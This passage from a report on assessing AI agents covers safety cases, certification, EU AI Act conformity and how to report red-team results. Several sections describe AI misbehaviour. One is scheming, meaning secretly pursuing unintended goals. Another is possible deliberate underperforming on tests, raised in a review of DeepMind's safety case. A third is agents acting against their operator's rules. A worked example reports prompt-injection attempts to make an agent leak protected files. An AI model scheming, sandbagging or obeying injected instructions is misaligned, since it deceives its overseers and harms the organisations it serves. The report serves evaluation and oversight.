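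The International Network's guide leaves out adversarial testing, most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. An evaluator who correctly followed only this guide could therefore learn little about how an agent responds to an attacker.

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why tests before release predict real behaviour poorly. Many benchmarks don't measure what their builders intended, good benchmark performance often doesn't carry over to real use, and nobody can foresee every way a general-purpose system will fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a larger role for independent testers, who would need deeper access to models than they usually get.

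Incident reporting is at an early stage too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that break its operator's rules or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, so a successful prompt injection wouldn't count, although it is the closest counterpart to the cryptographic flaws that researchers disclose publicly.

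### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute made them part of its research agenda in 2024. In a safety case, a test result is one piece of evidence, and the developer has to explain why it supports the claim. Critics can then challenge that explanation as well as the result.

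*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases against important parts of the argument. In one, they objected that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and that some of the tests were less independent than their number suggested. The same lack of independence was a problem with EUCLEAK, a cryptographic vulnerability that about 80 evaluations of similar products had missed. The reviewers also noted that DeepMind claimed the model lacked certain abilities, but the tests measured only its behaviour on particular tasks. They concluded that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't support a high-stakes deployment decision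 on their own.

A safety case can still become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI developers for treating safety cases mainly as justifications to write once the system exists. Safety engineers in other industries also use safety cases while designing a system, when they can still change the design if the argument fails.

### Certificates for agents

AIUC-1 is a new certification for AI agents that covers risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. It combines adversarial testing with an audit of how a company runs its agents. BSI, a British standards and certification company, carries out the audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the certificate helps organisations show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". NIST claimed much less for cryptographic modules in FIPS 140-2. *What to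 Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is more cautious than BSI and argues that a new certification has to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny.

Agent certificates also raise unsettled practical questions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks how someone dealing with an agent could check that a certificate belongs to that agent, and when an issuer should revoke it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that certificates under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, will go out of date quickly because AI tools keep finding new flaws. It proposes having an AI agent continuously retest each certified product. This would keep certificates current, but buyers would need assurance that the testing agent finds the flaws that matter.

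### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. The Act defines most high-risk systems by their use, so an agent that screens job applicants would be covered, while one that sorts a private inbox probably would not. Providers of most standalone systems may carry out the assessment themselves, whereas a FIPS 140 validation requires tests by an accredited laboratory.

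These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment now in force postponed the date for standalone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary standards first. Cryptographic testers could start from a published standard, though it sometimes turned out to be flawed.

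The postponed duties also include human oversight and monitoring after sale, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. Monitoring matters for agents because it can reveal failures that tests before release did not cover.

### Rewriting "the agent passed suite X"

Certificates for cryptographic modules name a version and an operating environment. A claim about an agent needs more detail, because its security also depends on its tools, its permissions and how hard the testers tried. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, sets out reporting principles for developers, governments and independent evaluators alike. Here is how an evaluator might rewrite "the agent passed suite X", with invented details:

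> We tested version 3.2 of the agent, using the model build of 1 November 2026 and the standard instructions. It could read all incoming email and send email only within the company. Web browsing was off. Four experienced testers adapted their attacks to its replies. In 80 hours they tried 6,000 times, 30 times in each of 200 scenarios, to make it send protected files to an unauthorised colleague, and never succeeded. With the same settings, the agent completed 91% of 500 ordinary tasks. This result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools or permissions change.

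This version is much more useful to a buyer. The 91% figure shows that the agent did not resist every attack by doing nothing. The testers' hours and methods show what kind of attacker the result covers, so a company that expects more persistent attackers knows it needs further tests. The expiry date is a judgement, since no formula gives the right interval, but it means that someone must review the result after that date.

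The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of attempts. If all 6,000 attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.05% per attempt. But 30 attempts at the same scenario probably have a lot in common, so it is safer to count each scenario once. The rule then gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of similar scenarios in which these testers would succeed within 30 attempts.

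A vendor could still misuse a claim like this by testing an unrealistically restricted agent. If customers normally turn web browsing on, the result above doesn't apply to the product they use, even though the claim is true. Patel found that buyers rarely check whether a certificate covers the parts they rely on. The evaluator should therefore test the settings that most customers use, or state next to the result that most customers use different ones.
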